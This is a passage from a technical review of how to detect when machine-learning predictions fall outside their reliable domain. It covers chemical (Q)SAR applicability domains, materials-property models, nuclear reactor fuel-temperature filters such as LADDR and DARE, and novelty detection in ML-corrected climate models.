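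The distance also did not track the trust score, since low-trust predictions on the unlabelled turbines had a slightly smaller average distance than high-trust ones. Potts and colleagues take this as evidence that distance alone is insufficient and that combining several signals works better. They may be right, but the same pattern could arise if the trust score were wrong on those turbines, and nobody can tell which explanation is correct without emissions measurements.

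The trust score could also underestimate the largest errors on the unlabelled turbines, because the inputs to the model that predicts the errors are novel too. That model is made of decision trees, which can't extend a trend beyond their training data. If the uncertainty of a new prediction is twice the highest value in the validation data, the trees treat it like a value at the upper edge of that range.

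The networks' predictions of future sensor readings provide an indirect check, because they can be compared with actual readings on every turbine. Across the unlabelled fleet, these predictions were less accurate at lower trust levels. But a network could predict temperatures well and still be wrong about emissions, for instance if a worn burner produced more NOx at the same temperatures. Potts and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't validate the emissions errors on the unlabelled turbines, and call for tests on more turbines with measured emissions. Temporary measurements on a few of the 56, covering all three trust levels, would show whether the low-trust emissions predictions are less accurate.

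## Chemicals and materials: the applicability domain

If a novelty flag casts doubt on a prediction about a silicon wafer, an engineer can measure the wafer, but checking a prediction of a chemical's toxicity may take a slow, expensive animal test. Companies therefore use (quantitative) structure–activity relationships, or (Q)SARs, which are models that predict what a substance does from its chemical structure. The Q is in brackets because the term also covers models that only give yes-or-no predictions.

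The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the chemicals law known as REACH, allows a company to use a model's result instead of a test if four conditions are met. The model's scientific validity must be established, the substance must fall within the model's applicability domain, the result must be adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and the company must document the method. Under the stricter rules for biocides, such as disinfectants, a company can use a model's result to indicate that a hazard is present but not that it is absent, according to guidance from ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency.

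In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on principles for judging these models. Under these principles, developers should provide a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined applicability domain, suitable measures of how well the model fits and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation in terms of mechanism. The OECD asked for a domain because each model is a simplification that can make reliable predictions only for certain types of chemical structure, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action.

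The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes the domain as the chemical structures and responses for which a model predicts "with a given reliability". Responses are the model's outputs, so training inputs alone can't establish this domain. The OECD doesn't prescribe a method for defining the domain, but it notes that a narrower one generally improves a model's measured performance, since developers should measure performance inside it. A model with excellent reported accuracy may therefore apply to few of the substances a regulator needs to assess.

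Experience with the 2004 principles showed that even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions, so the 2023 framework added four principles for individual predictions. The input should be correct, the substance should be within the domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the outcome should suit the regulatory purpose. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, assessors should normally disregard the prediction unless they have a good reason to keep it, such as testing being technically impossible. For substances near the boundary, assessors decide based on a separate assessment of reliability.

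This assessment uses evidence that a novelty score leaves out, such as the model's accuracy on similar substances with measured values. High accuracy on those substances can support a prediction even outside the domain, for instance if nobody had tested that kind of substance when the developers built the model. Knowledge of mechanisms can also count against a prediction inside the domain. If a model predicts that a substance won't cause skin allergies but chemists know that it binds to proteins, one way such allergies arise, the prediction needs further explanation. The OECD suggests that a thorough assessment of this kind may offer more insight than the domain itself.

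How much error is tolerable can also differ between substances. In one of the OECD's examples, a regulatory decision depends on whether a substance's solubility in water is above or below 0.10 mg per litre, and a model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty. An assessor can't decide from that prediction, although the same uncertainty might not matter for a substance with a predicted solubility of 50 mg per litre.

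Developers don't always state a domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of how chemicals disrupt thyroid hormones, found no explicit domain for 32 models, about 37% of the total.

### Boxes, leverage and neighbours

The simplest domain is the box formed by the training ranges of a compound's descriptors, which are numbers that describe its structure, such as molecular weight. As with height and arm span, the box fails to flag unusual combinations of ordinary values.

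Leverage takes combinations into account. For a new compound with descriptors x, it is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where X is a table with one row for each of the n training compounds and one column for each of the p descriptors. A model with a constant term also needs a column of ones in X and a matching 1 in x. The usual warning cutoff is

h* = 3(p + 1)/n.

The training compounds' leverages average (p + 1)/n, so the cutoff is three times the average. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a study of how a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals activates a receptor in human cells, combines this cutoff with a box.

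Suppose five training compounds have values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for a single descriptor. The leverage of a new compound is then 1/5 plus one-tenth of its squared distance from the mean, and the cutoff is 1.2. A compound at 6 has a leverage of 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so it passes even though it is outside the box. A compound at 7 has a leverage of 1.8 and gets a warning.

Leverage is Mahalanobis distance in another form, since h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1). With two descriptors and many training compounds, the warning cutoff corresponds to a D² of about 8, close to the limit of 9.2 used earlier for Gaussian data. Leverage therefore has the same weakness as Mahalanobis distance, in that if the training compounds formed a ring, its empty centre would get the lowest possible score.

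In linear regression, if the true relation is linear and the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, the expected squared error for a new compound with leverage h is exactly σ²(1 + h). With 100 training compounds and four descriptors, the cutoff is 0.15. The root-mean-square error there is only 7% larger than σ, and it reaches 2σ only at a leverage of 3, 20 times the cutoff. Compounds beyond the cutoff are risky mainly because the relation may stop being linear there, which leverage can't measure.

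A third kind of domain uses the distance to the nearest training compounds, often averaged over several neighbours. A single limit on this distance works poorly if some chemical families are more crowded than others. If neighbours are typically 0.2 apart in one family and 1.5 apart in another, a limit of 1 accepts a compound 0.9 away from the crowded family but rejects one 1.2 away from the sparse family, even though the first is much more unusual for its surroundings. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, addressed this with thresholds that depend on how the training data are distributed.

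These definitions don't agree on which compounds to exclude. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* found that convex hulls and density estimates placed the most test compounds outside the domain, which limited the use of the models. Distance-based methods excluded a more reasonable number, but some distance measures gave worse performance statistics for the models. Several badly predicted compounds were outside the domain under most definitions, which is some evidence that the domains were useful. The comparison also depended on the test set, since aligning the box with the main directions in which the descriptors vary made little difference on one set but a significant difference on another.

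*A Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship for Human Plasma Protein Binding* applied four definitions of the applicability domain to 42 test compounds, using a model of how strongly chemicals bind to proteins in the blood. An aligned box excluded three compounds, and a limit on Euclidean distance excluded two. Distance to the nearest neighbours excluded two compounds when it used five neighbours and one when it used 25. The model had small errors on the outlying compounds, so the flags seem to have been false alarms. With so few exclusions, the comparison can't show which definition is best at finding errors.

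*QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* uses a more informative test. It reports both how much performance improves when predictions outside the domain are removed and what share of the chemicals remains. A plot of the error of accepted predictions against the share rejected shows the same trade-off.

### A hull around the accurate predictions

Materials scientists use regression models to screen hypothetical compounds before making them or running slower physics calculations. An applicability domain could show which predictions need no further check. Askenazi, Lazar and Grinberg looked for such a domain by drawing a convex hull around materials that their models predicted accurately (*Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science*, 2023).

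They used six data sets. Two contained the formation energies and band gaps of transparent conducting oxides made from aluminium, gallium and indium. Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, and the band gap largely determines whether a material conducts electricity. Two more covered the same properties for perovskites, a family of crystals with a common structure. The last two covered the size of the repeating unit in perovskite oxides and the movement of impurities through metals.

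A hull around the 5% of materials with the smallest errors also enclosed many with large errors. Askenazi and colleagues therefore searched for the hull that minimised

F = −N + Σ f(eᵢ),

where N is the number of materials inside and eᵢ is the prediction error for material i. The penalty f is zero for errors below a chosen tolerance and grows exponentially with the error above it. Including a well-predicted material lowers F by 1, while including a badly predicted one might raise it by 20. The search removed materials at random, put some back, and continued until F reached a minimum.

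They built the hulls in five dimensions, the most the available software could handle, using the five most important features or combinations of features. The model's errors determine the boundary, so this method isn't novelty detection in the strict sense. It can exclude a region full of training data if the model predicts badly there.

Askenazi and colleagues built each hull from 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. In five of the six data sets, essentially all the test points with large errors were outside the hull. In the sixth, which covered the band gap of perovskites, the hull didn't separate good predictions from bad. The researchers suggest that this band gap depends on something missing from the features. If so, no boundary drawn in those features could isolate the errors.

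For the oxides and most of the perovskite data, errors were low inside the hull. Most errors outside it were also low, but some were large. Being inside the hull is therefore good evidence that a prediction is accurate, but being outside is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a hull contains 600 of 1,000 materials, and 1% of the predictions inside it and 10% of those outside are wrong. Flagging everything outside would catch 40 of the 46 wrong predictions, but 360 of the 400 flags would be false alarms.

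Whether that is acceptable depends on what researchers do with flagged materials. If they check each one with a physics calculation, they avoid 600 calculations and miss six errors. If they discard flagged materials, they lose 360 good predictions, possibly including those for the unusual compounds they hoped to find.

Askenazi and colleagues also defined a reliable region for perovskite oxides using chemistry alone. These crystals have the formula ABO₃, where A and B are metal atoms. In compounds that chemists can make at ordinary pressure, the charges on A and B typically add up to 6, which balances the charge on the oxygen. The atoms must also fit together, as measured by the tolerance factor

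t = (R_A + R_O) / (√2 (R_B + R_O)),

where each R is the radius of an atom in its charged form. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and values from 0.9 to 1.1 are typical of compounds that chemists can make.

| Perovskite oxides | Mean absolute error (Å) | Standard deviation of error (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.026 | 0.047 |
| Balanced charges | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Balanced charges and a good fit | 0.018 | 0.019 |

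The errors are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Applying both rules reduced the mean error by about 30% but the largest error by about 90%, from 1.05 to 0.11 Å. As with the wafers, the main benefit was avoiding rare, large errors.

Unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main reason for those errors, because the training data included many kinds of chemically unrealistic combinations. An input-only novelty detector might therefore have accepted many of these compounds as familiar. Askenazi and colleagues think unrealistic compounds behave in too many different ways for a model to learn a common pattern. Including them in the training data also slightly reduced the accuracy of predictions for realistic compounds.

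### Density tested against errors and error estimates

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, returned to a score that depends only on the training inputs. They used kernel density estimation and defined the dissimilarity of a new input x as

d = 1 − p̂(x)/p̂_max,

where p̂_max is the highest estimated density at any training point. A score of 0 means that x is in the most crowded part of the training data. Their bumps are not Gaussian and fall to exactly zero at a fixed distance, so a score of 1 means that no training point is within that distance.

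They tested the score on four materials data sets and one artificial one, with four types of regression model. They obtained unfamiliar test inputs by sorting the data into two or three clusters, training the models without one cluster and testing them on it. They also tested the models on ordinary random splits. They counted a prediction as unacceptable if its error exceeded the mean absolute deviation of the training outputs. This tolerance is very generous, since it is roughly the average error from always predicting the mean.

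Schultz and colleagues chose the cutoff that maximised the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predictions the filter keeps that are acceptable) and recall (the share of acceptable predictions that it keeps). The results for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, were as follows.

| Data set | Acceptable, all predictions | Acceptable, after filtering | Acceptable predictions kept |
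|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of impurities in metals | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Artificial data | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| Embrittlement of irradiated steel | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Strength of steel | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Temperature at which superconductivity begins | 62% | 62% | 100% |

The diffusion result is impressive. At these rates, the filter would flag about 470 of 1,000 predictions, catching 95% of the unacceptable ones and raising only about 60 false alarms. Its flags were correct much more often than those on the wafers, but the test was also easier because removing whole clusters made 43% of the predictions unacceptable, a rate far too high for routine use.

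The last three rows show no benefit, because the figures match those from accepting every prediction. The same is true of seven of the 20 combinations of data set and model. The F1 score can hide this, because accepting every prediction gives a seemingly good F1 of 0.77 when 62% of them are acceptable. The density score was still somewhat informative in these cases, since it ranked predictions better than the baseline in all 20 combinations. A stricter cutoff could have made use of that ranking, but it would also have rejected more good predictions. Schultz and colleagues recommend changing the cutoff when precision is too low.

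For most combinations, the chosen cutoff rounded to 1.00, so the score mainly flagged inputs with almost no training data nearby. This fits the earlier calculation for bins.

The score was less useful with a strict tolerance. On the artificial data, when Schultz and colleagues reduced the permitted error from 1 to 0.25 times the mean absolute deviation, 97% of the accepted predictions still fell within it. When they reduced it to 0.01 times, only 19% did. Density could separate useful predictions from nearly useless ones but couldn't identify the extremely accurate ones.

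Individual errors are partly random, so Schultz and colleagues also grouped predictions by dissimilarity and calculated the root-mean-square error of each group. A density cutoff perfectly separated the acceptable groups from the others in 16 of the 20 combinations. They acknowledge that grouping makes perfect separation easier and that choosing the cutoff on the same groups can cause overfitting. Their finding that error generally rose with dissimilarity is more dependable.

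They also tested whether density could show when a model's own error estimates were unreliable. Each model was an ensemble, and the spread of its members' predictions, after a correction based on past errors, served as the estimated error σ̂. If such estimates are accurate, the ratio

z = (y − ŷ)/σ̂,

where ŷ is the predicted value, should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Schultz and colleagues measured the area between the actual cumulative distribution of z and the ideal one, then compared it with the area for a naive model that always predicts the mean and gives the same error estimate for every input.

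Density separated good groups from bad perfectly in nine of the 20 combinations, including all five with random forests. It did much worse with some other models, and in two cases it did no better than the baseline. With random forests, the error estimates generally became unreliable at a lower dissimilarity than the predictions did. The cutoffs for steel strength were 0.85 for predictions and 0.65 for error estimates, and those for diffusion were 1.00 for predictions and 0.46 for error estimates. A prediction can therefore be acceptable while its stated error is misleading, and users can treat a density flag as a reason not to rely on a narrow error bar.

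In another experiment, Schultz and colleagues shuffled the outputs of the artificial data so that they had no relation to the inputs. The random forest then did worse than predicting the mean at every level of dissimilarity, and no density cutoff could identify acceptable predictions.

Density estimation also becomes harder with many features. For the diffusion data, the F1 score was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000. Schultz and colleagues recommend first selecting a modest number of relevant features.

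*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applied its method to models of 33 materials properties. The published models give each new prediction two labels, each marking it as inside or outside the domain. One is based on the expected size of the error, and the other on the quality of the error estimate.

### New elements are often easy to predict

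Schultz and colleagues made test inputs unfamiliar by removing clusters from the same feature space in which they measured density. Materials researchers more often create an out-of-distribution test with a rule, such as removing every compound that contains oxygen. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such rules produce inputs that are hard to predict.

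One study ran more than 700 tests using three large databases of calculated materials properties. In each test, a model was trained on all but one category of material, then used to predict the properties of materials in that category. The categories included single elements, whole rows and columns of the periodic table, and types of crystal symmetry. The main property predicted was formation energy.

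The accuracy measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average of the test values. In the Materials Project database, a neural network that represents crystals as connected atoms scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out of training. A simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%. The neural network did even better when crystals were left out by symmetry, scoring above 0.95 for every group in the finest classification.

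The models could make predictions for compounds of an element absent from training because their inputs described each element by properties such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table. An unseen element's values can then fall between those of familiar elements. A language model that received crystal descriptions as text did well on ordinary tests but performed worst in most tests with a missing element. Li and colleagues suggest that it treated the missing element's name as an unrelated new word. Whether an input is novel therefore depends on how the model represents it as well as on the material itself.

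Predictions were poor for compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and the neural network systematically overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds. Its predictions for oxygen compounds still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so they could help rank candidates even though they would be unreliable as estimates of the energy itself.

Li and colleagues distinguish between inputs whose distribution differs from that of the training data in some attribute and inputs that lie outside the region the training data covers in the model's representation. To identify the second kind, they reduced the representation to two dimensions and estimated the density of training data around each test material.

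A model trained without magnesium compounds was much less accurate on the 24% of them outside well-covered regions than on the 76% inside. When oxygen was left out instead, 87% of the oxygen compounds were outside, where R² was near 0, while R² was above 0.9 for those inside. In the hydrogen test, R² was 0.8 for the 13% of compounds inside. Density could thus be used to identify bad predictions in an easy category and good predictions in hard ones, which a rule based on elements could not do.

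In a test that counted every magnesium compound as novel, a detector that flagged them all would score perfectly, even though most of them resembled the training data. A detector that flagged only the outlying quarter of these compounds would score poorly but be more useful for finding errors.

Average error tended to fall as the density score rose, but individual errors varied widely at the same density, so the score was still only a rough guide. The neural network learned its representation by training on known formation energies, so its density score wasn't based on inputs alone. Formation energy may also be an unusually favourable property for this method. Toxicity, by contrast, can depend on a particular fragment of a molecule. The OECD warns that general measures of molecular similarity may not be enough, because a fragment can be crucial for one property and irrelevant to another.

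Li and colleagues also tested whether more training data would improve the poor predictions. For categories within the region covered by the training data, such as materials with five or more elements, errors fell steadily as the training set grew. For hydrogen compounds, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen made the average error five times larger, even as the model improved on familiar materials. Developers who collect more data in response to novelty flags therefore need data from the flagged region, because more familiar data may make the flagged predictions worse.

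## Reactor fuel temperature: what a filter catches and what it throws away

A materials researcher who doubts a prediction can run a slower calculation, but the operators of a nuclear reactor may have only minutes to act. If a coolant pump slows, less coolant flows through the core and the fuel gets hotter. Operators generally can't measure the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, because obstructions in the fuel bundle limit where sensors can go. An experimental system called NAMAC (Nearly Autonomous Management and Control) uses a neural network to infer this temperature from other readings and recommends actions to the operators.

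In *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023) proposed LADDR (Laplacian distributed decay for reliability), a filter that accepts or rejects each of these predictions in real time. If the training data contain no similar case, LADDR rejects the prediction, even if it is right, and a fallback takes over.

They tested LADDR on simulated accidents in the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a reactor with two pumps that circulate liquid sodium. In each simulation, one pump slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. The network's inputs are the total coolant flow through the core and the coolant temperature in the upper plenum, the space above the core. A prediction counts as right if it is within 10°C of the simulated fuel temperature.

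In 1,024 of the simulated events, the failing pump's final speed was between 51.6% and 100% of normal. Chen and colleagues used 10% of these data to train the network and build the filter, and kept the rest for testing. They also tested both on 250 events that were more severe, in which the pump slowed to between 0% and 38.7% of normal. None of these events were in the training data.

### How the score falls with distance

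LADDR's score for a new point x′ depends on its distance from the nearest training point x:

L = exp(−2D), where D = √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/βᵢ).

The score is 1 at a training point and falls towards 0 with distance, so a low score indicates novelty. Each βᵢ determines how quickly the score falls along one variable. Chen and colleagues call D a Mahalanobis distance, but they choose the β values instead of estimating variances from the data, and the formula ignores correlations. The score depends on distance to the nearest training point, not to the mean, so it would be low at the empty centre of the ring in the earlier example.

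Engineers can't easily interpret a β value, so Chen and colleagues set it by choosing an "extrapolation diameter", the width of the region around a training point where the score is at least 0.2. In their example, a training point lies at 0.5 on a scaled variable and the diameter is 0.36, so the score falls to 0.2 at 0.32 and 0.68.

LADDR accepts a prediction if its score is at least 0.5, a cutoff that Chen and colleagues call arbitrary. With exponential decay, the score reaches 0.5 at 43% of the distance at which it reaches 0.2. The filter in the example would therefore accept only points between about 0.42 and 0.58, a range less than half the extrapolation diameter. Small differences also add up across variables, so a point at the edge of the accepted range in two variables scores 0.38 rather than 0.5 and is rejected.

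Three measures describe the filter's performance:

- Peril is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong.
- Degradation is the share of right predictions that the filter rejects.
- Ineptitude is the share of all predictions that the filter handles badly, either by accepting a wrong one or by rejecting a right one.

Wider diameters generally increase peril and reduce degradation. Plant operators would minimise peril if safety matters most to them, or degradation if their priority is keeping the network in use.

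### Half of the predictions rejected

| | Familiar events | Unseen events |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Wrong, accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Wrong, rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Right, rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong before filtering | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Peril | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Degradation | 6.3% | 35.5% |
| Ineptitude | 8.0% | 28.8% |

On the unseen events, the filter caught 90% of the wrong predictions and cut the error rate from 26.7% of all predictions to 5.5% of those accepted. It rejected 7,270 of the 14,535 predictions, almost half. Rejecting half at random would have left the error rate at 26.7%, so the score was clearly informative. But 52% of the rejected predictions were within tolerance, and an ideal filter would have removed every error by rejecting only about a quarter of the predictions.

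The filter did much better on the familiar events. It rejected 26% of the predictions, and 81% of those were wrong.

Without a filter, every prediction is accepted, so the baseline ineptitude is the network's error rate. The filter reduced ineptitude from 24.2% to 8.0% on the familiar events but raised it from 26.7% to 28.8% on the unseen events. By this measure, the plant would have done slightly better on those unseen events without a filter.

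That comparison assumes that losing a right prediction is as bad as using a wrong one, which is hard to defend in a reactor. On the unseen events, the filter caught 3,487 wrong predictions but also discarded 3,783 right ones. It is therefore worth using if using a wrong prediction does at least 1.1 times as much harm as losing a right one. Chen and colleagues didn't test a fallback, so the harm from losing a right prediction is unknown.

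The counts in the table also cover only about 3% of the predictions for the unseen events. There are 250 of these events with 2,000 time steps each, so there should be 500,000 predictions. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they selected the ones they counted.

### Unseen events were barely harder to predict

The network's error rate rose only from 24.2% to 26.7% on the unseen events. It should have risen much more if novelty had caused most of the errors. The share of predictions that the filter rejected nearly doubled, and most of the extra predictions it rejected were correct.

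One reason is that Chen and colleagues made the network poor on purpose, so that the filter would have errors to catch. The network was wrong on a quarter of familiar events for reasons unrelated to novelty, and those errors could hide any extra ones that novelty causes. The error rates also don't show how large the errors were. A prediction 11°C off and one 100°C off both count as wrong, so the unseen events may have produced larger errors without producing many more of them.

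An experiment with a better network on the same reactor gave a very different result. Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023), in *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*, trained a network on 42 simulated events and tested it on three other groups of events. They set the tolerance at the 99th percentile of the network's training errors, which was below 5°C.

| Test events | Predictions | Wrong |
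|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 2,668 | 3% |
| More severe | 4,002 | 62% |
| Second pump does not speed up | 4,001 | 95% |

Novelty was clearly a major cause of error here. The stricter tolerance accounts for some of the difference between the two studies, but it can't explain why the error rate rose so steeply from one group to the next. Novelty detection is more useful for a network that is accurate on familiar inputs, because a larger share of its errors comes from unfamiliar ones.

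Wang and colleagues flagged predictions by the network's uncertainty, not by distance from the training data. They repeated each prediction 10,000 times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much the results varied. With a threshold taken from the training data, this method flagged 98% of the wrong predictions across the three groups and 5% of the right ones. It missed all 79 wrong predictions in the group that resembled the training data, though each was less than 5°C off.

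### The filter also checks the predicted temperature

LADDR caught 87% of the wrong predictions on the familiar events, where the inputs came from the same kind of accident as the training data. Input novelty alone is unlikely to have identified so many. LADDR did because its score uses the fuel temperature as well as the two inputs.

Chen and colleagues' description implies that the score uses the network's prediction of the new case's fuel temperature. Using the true temperature would be a serious flaw, because a working reactor couldn't supply it. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later report from the same group, confirms that the filter in LADDR's successor combines the new inputs with the network's prediction and compares the result with the training data. Only the training points need true temperatures, which come from the simulation,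 so an operator could run the filter during an accident.

In one example, the plenum temperature is 520°C and the flow is 350 kg per second. Training points lie close to these inputs, so a score based on inputs alone would be between 0.75 and 1. But if the network predicts a fuel temperature of 690°C, the full score, which also takes the prediction into account, is zero. In the training data, the fuel reached that temperature only when the plenum was hotter, between 530°C and 570°C, and the flow was below 280 kg per second.

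LADDR partly checks the network's answer against the answers to similar training cases, so it is not novelty detection in the strict sense. The tuning results suggest that this check matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues searched for the diameters that minimised each of the three measures on the training data. With all variables normalised, the diameters for the two inputs were 0.0254 every time, and only the diameter for fuel temperature changed. At 0.064, the filter accepted no wrong predictions but rejected 10.5% of the right ones. At 0.113, it accepted every right prediction, but 11.6% of those it accepted were wrong.

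If the temperatures of nearby training points are reliable enough to use for rejecting the network's predictions, they may be reliable enough to predict fuel temperature without the network. A nearest-neighbour regression would be easy to build with only two inputs, but Chen and colleagues don't compare the network with one.

### A successor that accepted no errors

Shorthill and colleagues call the successor DARE, for Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation. It averages the score over several nearby training points, so that one unusual training case can't make a prediction look reliable by itself. It then multiplies the average by a measure of the model's accuracy on its training data, which they set to 1 in their experiments. They used the three nearest training points and kept the tolerance of 10°C and the cutoff of 0.5.

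They trained a network on 125 simulated events and tested it on three sets of 255 events, with 510,000 predictions in each.

| Test events | Fuel temperature | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Degradation, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 606–698°C | 75% | 0 | 10.8% |
| Hotter | 606–728°C | 32% | 0 | 68.4% |
| Colder | 605–630°C | 41% | 0 | 46.0% |

The settings largely explain why there were no errors among more than 750,000 accepted predictions. Shorthill and colleagues set the score to fall to 0.2 at a distance of 10°C in either temperature, or 10 kg per second in flow, so it reaches 0.5 at a distance of 4.3. A prediction is accepted if the average of three scores is at least 0.5, which requires at least one of them to be 0.5 or higher. An accepted prediction is therefore within 4.3°C of the fuel temperature at some training point whose inputs are also within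 4.3 units of the new inputs.

For such a prediction to be more than 10°C off, the true fuel temperature would have to differ by more than 5.7°C between two nearly identical sets of inputs. This is unlikely in a smooth simulation without sensor noise, but in a real plant, noise or a factor missing from the two inputs could produce a difference that large. The reasoning is the same as for the Lipschitz bound, except that the filter checks how far the network's prediction is from the training value instead of assuming a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

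The zeros also depend on setting the distances cautiously. When Shorthill and colleagues tuned the distances for the best results on the training events, the filter accepted about 500 wrong predictions on the similar test events. They conclude that engineers should choose the distances by judgement and leave a margin.

Some of the reported counts conflict. The 68.4% degradation for the hotter events assumes that all 510,000 predictions were right, but a separate count for the unfiltered network lists 108,590 of them as wrong. If that count is correct and the filter accepted none of those wrong predictions, degradation was about 60%. For the colder events, the unfiltered network has a perfect accuracy score in one place and 121,195 wrong predictions in another. The general pattern probably holds despite these discrepancies, but the exact figures for the two unfamiliar sets are uncertain.

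In one of the hotter events, the filter accepted predictions for only the first 25 seconds of the 200-second simulation, because later conditions were too unlike the training data. It rejected 92% of the correct predictions in that event, including those for when the fuel was hottest, so an operator would lose the estimate just as the accident became severe.

Shorthill and colleagues defend such rejections, arguing that a right answer without nearby training data may be a coincidence and that an operator can't tell whether it is. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, in the events where the second pump didn't speed up, some predictions matched the true temperature even though the predicted curve didn't follow the course of the accident. The argument is persuasive for a network that has learned only from examples. It is weaker for models that also learn from physical equations, because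 the equations may justify their extrapolations. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that DARE would severely limit such models.

They also tested a faulty sensor. During one simulated accident, the plenum temperature reading drifted upwards by 0.1°C per second, which made it 20°C too high by the end. The filter rejected all 1,310 wrong predictions, along with 376 of the 691 right ones. Drift is easy to detect if it produces combinations of readings that never occurred in training, such as a hot plenum at full flow. With only two inputs, though, the drifting reading could also make the reactor appear to be in a different state that was seen in training. The network would then predict the temperature for that state, and the filter would accept the prediction.

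### What a better network would change

No plant would install a network that is wrong a quarter of the time. Suppose a better one is wrong in only 1% of cases, and LADDR performs as it did on the unseen events, catching 90% of the wrong predictions and rejecting 35.5% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 predictions, it would catch 90 errors and reject about 3,500 right predictions, or 39 for each error caught. At its rates for the familiar events, it would reject about seven for each error. These rates might not apply to a better network, whose remaining errors could be harder to detect, but operators should expect many more false alarms per error than the published counts suggest.

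The choice of thresholds also makes some results in this literature too optimistic. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used an ensemble of ten recurrent networks with 12 inputs and flagged predictions on which the networks disagreed. At their best setting, the method accepted three wrong predictions out of 11,578 and rejected 86 right ones. But they had chosen both the tolerance and the uncertainty threshold using the evaluation data. With both limits taken from the training data, the same ensemble accepted 978 wrong predictions and rejected 459 right ones. The better result came partly from relaxing the tolerance to 1.5°C, which reduced the number of predictions counted as wrong from 8,129 to 5,805.

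The tests of LADDR and DARE were also easy because they used only two inputs and one output. Chen and colleagues note that most training sets may have ten or more features. With more variables, the filter would need wider diameters or far more training data to avoid rejecting most predictions. On *DARE*, the laboratory's page for the software, Chen and Bao describe it as still in alpha and tested on only two types of neural network.

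Chen and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NIST for the view that trustworthiness is a critical barrier to adopting machine learning. Regulators have since sponsored further work. In a July 2025 report for the NRC, Idaho National Laboratory (2025) described how machine learning and other monitoring techniques could help plants meet requirements for testing equipment in service. The report does not address how to monitor the models themselves. Sweden's Radiation Safety Authority commissioned a review of the field, *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), but its conclusions are the reviewers' own, not the regulator's.

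## Climate models: switching off a learned correction

When a neural network adjusts the simulated atmosphere at every step of a climate simulation, the result becomes its next input, so a small error can carry the simulation steadily further from the training data. The reactor studies didn't have this problem, because a wrong estimate of the fuel temperature didn't affect the network's next inputs.

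Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, tried to break this cycle. Their climate model divides the atmosphere into 13,824 vertical columns about 200 km wide, each with 79 levels. Every 15 simulated minutes, it uses physical equations to update the temperature, humidity and wind at each level. The grid is too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms, so the model approximates their effects, which introduces biases. A model with a 3 km grid is more accurate but requires far too much computation for routine use over many years.

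### A correction that feeds on its own results

The researchers first ran the coarse model for a year while continually pulling it towards a 3 km simulation. The pull on each value x was

y = (x_fine − x)/τ,

where x_fine is the matching value in the 3 km simulation and τ is three hours. If the coarse model is 1.5°C too cold at some level, the pull is 0.5°C per hour, or 0.125°C over one step. They then trained a neural network to predict the pulls from the state of the column, its latitude, its surface elevation and the incoming sunlight. Once trained, the network can supply the pulls without the 3 km simulation.

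The corrected model changes each column x at the rate

dx/dt = f(X) + η(x) g(x),

where f is the physics, which depends on the whole atmosphere X, and g is the network's correction. The detector η equals 1 if the column looks familiar and 0 if it looks novel. A flagged column therefore evolves by physics alone for that step, while its neighbours keep their corrections. Sanford and colleagues trained the detector on the same 2.8 million columns as the network, without the pulls, so this is novelty detection in the strict sense.

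Suppose, as a made-up example, that at each step the physics removes 10% of a column's temperature error, but the correction, which gets worse in unfamiliar conditions, adds 15%. The error then grows by 5% per step, and an error of 0.1°C exceeds 100°C after 142 steps. A detector that turns the correction off above 1°C holds the error at about 1°C, because the error shrinks whenever the correction is off and grows when the correction is back on. A detector with a 5°C threshold also prevents runaway growth, but it holds the error at about 5°C.

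### A box and a support vector machine

The simpler of the two detectors, a min-max box, passes a column if its temperature at every level lies between the lowest and highest training values for that level. Those ranges cover the whole globe for a year, so a column could combine the surface air of a polar winter with the upper air of the tropics and still pass. The box is a cruder test of extrapolation than a convex hull, which would exclude many such combinations.

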